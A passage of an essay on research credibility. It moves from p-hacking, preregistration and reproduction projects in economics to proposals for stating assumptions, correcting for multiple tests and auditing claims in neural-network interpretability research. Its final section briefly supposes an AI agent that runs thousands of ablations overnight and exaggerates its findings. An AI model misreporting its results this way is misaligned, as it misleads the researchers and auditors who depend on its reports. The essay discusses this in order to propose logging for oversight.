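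One possible reason is that a researcher who uses instruments has more choices to make. Another is that editors may be more willing to publish a trial that finds no effect. Instruments' F-statistics also bunched just above the usual threshold of 10, and studies with weaker instruments had more results close to the significance thresholds. Peer review seemed to make no difference, since working papers and their published versions had similar patterns. Brodeur and colleagues also found no improvement since 2005–2011.

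The case against difference-in-differences is weaker. The method's gap with randomized trials was no longer clear after allowing for differences between fields and journals. In a comment on the article, Kranz and Pütz (2022) also raised the problem of rounding. A published estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z of 2, which is just significant, but the unrounded numbers could give a z anywhere from 1 to 5. After they adjusted for rounding, the evidence of p-hacking in difference-in-differences studies at the 5% threshold disappeared. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) pointed out in their reply that Kranz and Pütz had reproduced the original results.

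Economics still compares well with political science and sociology. Close to the significance threshold, it had 1.1 significant results for each insignificant one, while older samples from the other two fields had more than two.

### Pre-analysis plans

In a pre-analysis plan, researchers state before seeing the results which outcomes they will measure, whom they will include and which analyses they will run. A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses of a program that has no effect, testing each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant effect, compared with 5% for a researcher who committed to a single analysis.

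Preregistration can mean as little as an entry in a public registry saying that a trial will take place. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) studied 15,992 tests from randomized trials in 15 leading journals. Registrations often came with no plan, or with one too vague to restrict what the researchers did later. In the 2022 version of the study, preregistered trials showed no less p-hacking than other trials, but those with a complete plan showed significantly less.

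This is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody assigned the plans at random and careful researchers may be more likely to write complete ones. Plans also suit trials better than natural experiments, where the data usually exist before the study begins and readers can't be sure that the researcher hadn't already looked. Neural network researchers face the same problem because they could run an experiment in minutes and then register the result as a prediction. A prediction about a network that nobody has trained yet would be more convincing.

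### Reproduction projects

The largest recent check on published social science is SCORE, a program with 865 researchers and funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They tested papers from 2009 to 2018 in three ways, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives these results for all fields together:

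| Test | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same analysis of the same data | 143 | 54% matched precisely and 74% at least approximately |
| Other reasonable analyses of the same data | 100 | 74% of the reanalyses led to the same conclusion, and 34% gave almost the same effect |
| The same question with new data | 164 | 49% replicated |

Effects in the new data were less than half as large as the original ones. Some decline was likely even without misconduct, because the program selected only papers that had reported a significant result.

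*Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first test in detail. The biggest obstacle was missing data, since only 24% of 600 papers had data available. The rate of approximate success falls from 74% to 17.5% if papers that nobody could check count as failures. The lower rate is a fair measure of how many results an outsider could confirm, but it exaggerates how many papers contain errors.

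The accepted manuscript breaks the results down by field, though its overall rates are about a percentage point lower than the published ones. Data were available for 51% of economics papers but only 10% of finance papers. Of the 33 papers analysts tested in economics and finance combined, 67% matched precisely and 73% matched at least approximately. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error for the 73% figure runs from 58% to 86%. In the four fields other than economics and political science, only 38% matched precisely.

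Success also depended on what the original researchers had shared. Across all fields, analysts at least approximately reproduced the results of 91% of papers when they had both the data and the code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

### Replication files and data editors

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading journals, tries to prevent such problems before publication. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires researchers to provide every program that turns the raw data into the final results, even if they can't share the data. According to a 2022 article that Lars Vilhuber co-wrote, earlier rules of this kind made files more available but did not necessarily make results reproducible. The association therefore appointed Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018. His team checks whether the files reproduce the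 results before a journal gives an article final acceptance.

The AEA Data Editor's team now handles about 400 articles a year. Its website lists 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 each, which suggests that many replication packages need a second round of checks.

Miske and colleagues provide some evidence on whether such policies work:

| Journal's policy | Papers with data available | Precise matches among papers tested |
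|---|---|---|
| None of these | 16.0% | 40.3% |
| Data required | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Data and code required | 66.2% | 71.9% |
| Data, code and a check by the journal | 100.0% | 65.0% |

Requiring data seems to help a great deal, although fields where sharing is already more common may also be more likely to require it. The last row provides little evidence about data editors, because only two of the 62 journals ran checks in 2018 and the AEA team started its work in 2019, after the last papers in the sample had come out.

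A successful check means only that the published numbers follow from the data and the code. LaLonde's misleading nonexperimental estimates would have passed. Bergh and Wichardt (2024), in *On Credibility and Causality in Economics*, argue that economists now pay too much attention to the quality of single studies. They borrow criteria that the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. Some concern the study itself, such as the size of the effect and whether there was an experiment, and others concern its fit with outside knowledge, such as whether different people have found the same thing in different places. Bergh and Wichardt worry that ever stricter demands on each study will leave economics with fewer and more similar studies.

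### Identification assumptions in interpretability papers

Lin and Liu, who want interpretability researchers to adopt economists' habit of defending an identification strategy, looked at current practice in ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three others partly did so. The two that kept these matters apart were both studies of flaws in interpretability methods. These are the assumptions that common scores leave untested:

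| Method | Usual score | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | The effect did not pass through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Amplifying a sparse autoencoder's feature | Change in behavior | The features are the network's own basic units |
| Causal abstraction | Success rate of swaps | The search found a real match and did not create one |
| Probing followed by ablation | Drop in performance | The concept is in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

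A second audit covered 30 papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 treated a validation score as causal support, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements. This evidence is much weaker than it seems because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, and an abstract can hardly show whether the main text has such a section.

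The coders also often disagreed. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance, so kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for the use of validation scores. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, since clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. That may be partly true, but the low agreement also makes the counts unreliable.

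Even the audit of full papers seems harsh in places. It lists no test that could have refuted Wang and colleagues' claims about GPT-2 small, although they had searched for sets of heads on which their circuit and the full model disagreed, and had reported large disagreements. Lin and Liu also criticize Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only later.

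### The disclosure rule

Lin and Liu propose that conferences require five things of a paper:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports only an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy.
3. A numbered section lists each assumption, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, the paper tests it, shows how the results would change if it failed, or says what finding would count against it.
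5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

For example, a paper on the GPT-2 circuit would state that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference measures the behavior of interest.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering, so a method only needs to work. Lin and Liu reply that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims, and that other papers can describe their results without causal language. Another objection is that the field is too young for formal rules. Lin and Liu answer that researchers already rely on these assumptions, whether or not they write them down, and that the rule allows any causal framework.

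The more serious worry is that researchers will paste in standard paragraphs that nobody reads. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate, but the record in economics suggests this won't be enough to make results trustworthy. Economists expect papers that use instrumental variables to defend the exclusion restriction, yet these papers showed the most selective reporting. Readers can use stated assumptions to judge a design, but they can't learn from them how many other analyses the researcher tried.

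### False positives from free experiments

Trying many analyses is especially easy with a neural network. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and tests whether its average effect on some behavior differs from zero. If the true average effect of every head is zero, a test at the 5% level will still produce

144 × 0.05 = 7.2

false positives on average. The researcher might then think of a plausible role for each of the seven heads and describe them as a circuit. Trying three kinds of ablation, two output measures and five sets of prompts would mean 30 tests per head, or 4,320 in all, and about 216 false positives.

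The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 144 tests, the threshold falls to about 0.035%, so a result's z must be above about 3.6 instead of 1.96. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%. Real effects also become harder to detect, so the researcher needs about 2.5 times as many prompts to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a given effect. That may take a few more minutes of computing, whereas an economist would need 2.5 times as many schools. Less strict methods instead limit the expected share of false positives among the reported results.

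Another remedy is to search on one set of prompts and test the findings on held-out prompts. Of the seven false positives, only about 0.36 on average would pass a second test at the 5% level. Held-out prompts also give a fairer estimate of each effect's size, because the researcher picked those heads for their large first estimates, which are probably too high. But if the held-out prompts use the same templates, the researcher still won't know whether the finding holds for other wording.

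Very large samples create a different problem. Hardly any head has an average effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Suppose a head changes the logit difference by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between prompts. Its z-score is about 0.16 with 1,000 prompts but 5 with a million, even though the effect is tiny compared with the model's average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers therefore need to report effect sizes as well as significance.

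More prompts also don't help if an assumption is wrong. If someone mistook the effect of noising a head for the head's own effect, running a million more prompts would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

### Confidence bounds that allow repeated checks

Researchers often check their results while an experiment is running and stop when they like the results. When the true effect is zero, someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 19% of the time.

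*Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a remedy. The researcher first declares which prompts and interventions a claim covers and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The method then calculates a confidence sequence, a range that is updated after every test and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average score at every step. The researcher can therefore stop testing at any time without losing this guarantee.

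The simplest version widens the range to account for repeated checks. With 2,000 tests, this range is the average plus or minus 0.07, compared with plus or minus 0.03 for a standard range that assumes someone looks only once. A second version is based on betting. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the value is wrong, at odds that would be fair if it were right. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method therefore rules out any value against which the gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the range. This range shrinks quickly when scores vary little. On GPT-2 small, it was only about plus or minus 0.005 after 2,000 tests.

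The method also lets researchers test likely failures more often without distorting the average. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the interventions the claim covers, but the researcher uses it in 40% of tests because it often exposes mistakes. Each of those tests then gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and each of the other tests gets a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

Declaring the interventions matters because the score can depend heavily on them. One experiment compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two gave the same answer 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of having its activation swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

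On the indirect-object task, restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97% of the model's normal behavior on average, and 357 tests were enough to show that the true figure was at least 95%. But circuits with 3, 7, 9 and 11 heads also recovered 96 to 97%, so precise bounds can't show which circuit, if any, is the right explanation. The paper likewise describes the method as solving the problem of estimation, not identification.

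### Auditing claims against guidelines

Other researchers want to check whole studies. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, begin with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want auditors to be able to detect such problems by checking studies against agreed guidelines. Their examples include:

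| Problem | What an auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| The explanation fails on unfamiliar data | Tests on altered inputs and on data kept out of the study |
| The researchers chose favorable examples | Results on random or complete data, including failures |
| The method finds patterns in anything | The same method applied to a random network |
| The evidence is only correlational | Ablation, patching or a similar intervention |

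The third check would catch misleading results from sparse autoencoders as well as from probes. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features even in language models with random weights.

Lan and colleagues propose to develop the guidelines on a public website. Researchers would post failed replications, small corrections and unfinished results, which now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. They would also debate proposed guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one turned out to be wrong, the software would lower the rating of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. For example, evidence that autoencoder features are not a network's basic units would affect every claim that assumes they are.

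Some researchers fear that standards will discourage new ideas, and Lan and colleagues respond that the guidelines should be minimal and easy to change. Others think a method's practical success is proof enough, but Lan and colleagues point out that someone still has to define success. If a method is meant to steer a model's behavior, for instance, people need to agree on what good steering is and test it on realistic cases.

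Getting people to check each other's results is the harder problem, because the work brings little prestige. The website does not yet have users. Lan and colleagues suggest that reviewers could build a public record of their contributions, much as programmers do. The AEA can offer a stronger incentive, because researchers' files must pass its check before they can publish in its journals. Interpretability conferences could set a similar condition, and running the code for a small model would often take little compute.

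### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents could make both selective reporting and auditing much easier. Hull's reanalysis of economics papers relied on such agents. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang 2026) presents an AI-assisted workflow that finds a paper's files, sets up the software, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. Xu and Yang applied it to a sample of 384 studies from three top political science journals.

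Agents could also run the experiments themselves. An agent that ran thousands of ablations overnight and exaggerated its findings would produce false positives faster than any economist running regressions. But agents would be easier to audit in one respect, because software can automatically record every experiment they run, while an economist's abandoned regressions usually leave no public trace. With a complete log, an auditor could see that an agent had tried 4,320 tests before reporting seven heads, and could correct for that number of tests. Someone would still have to publish the log and check the write-up against it.
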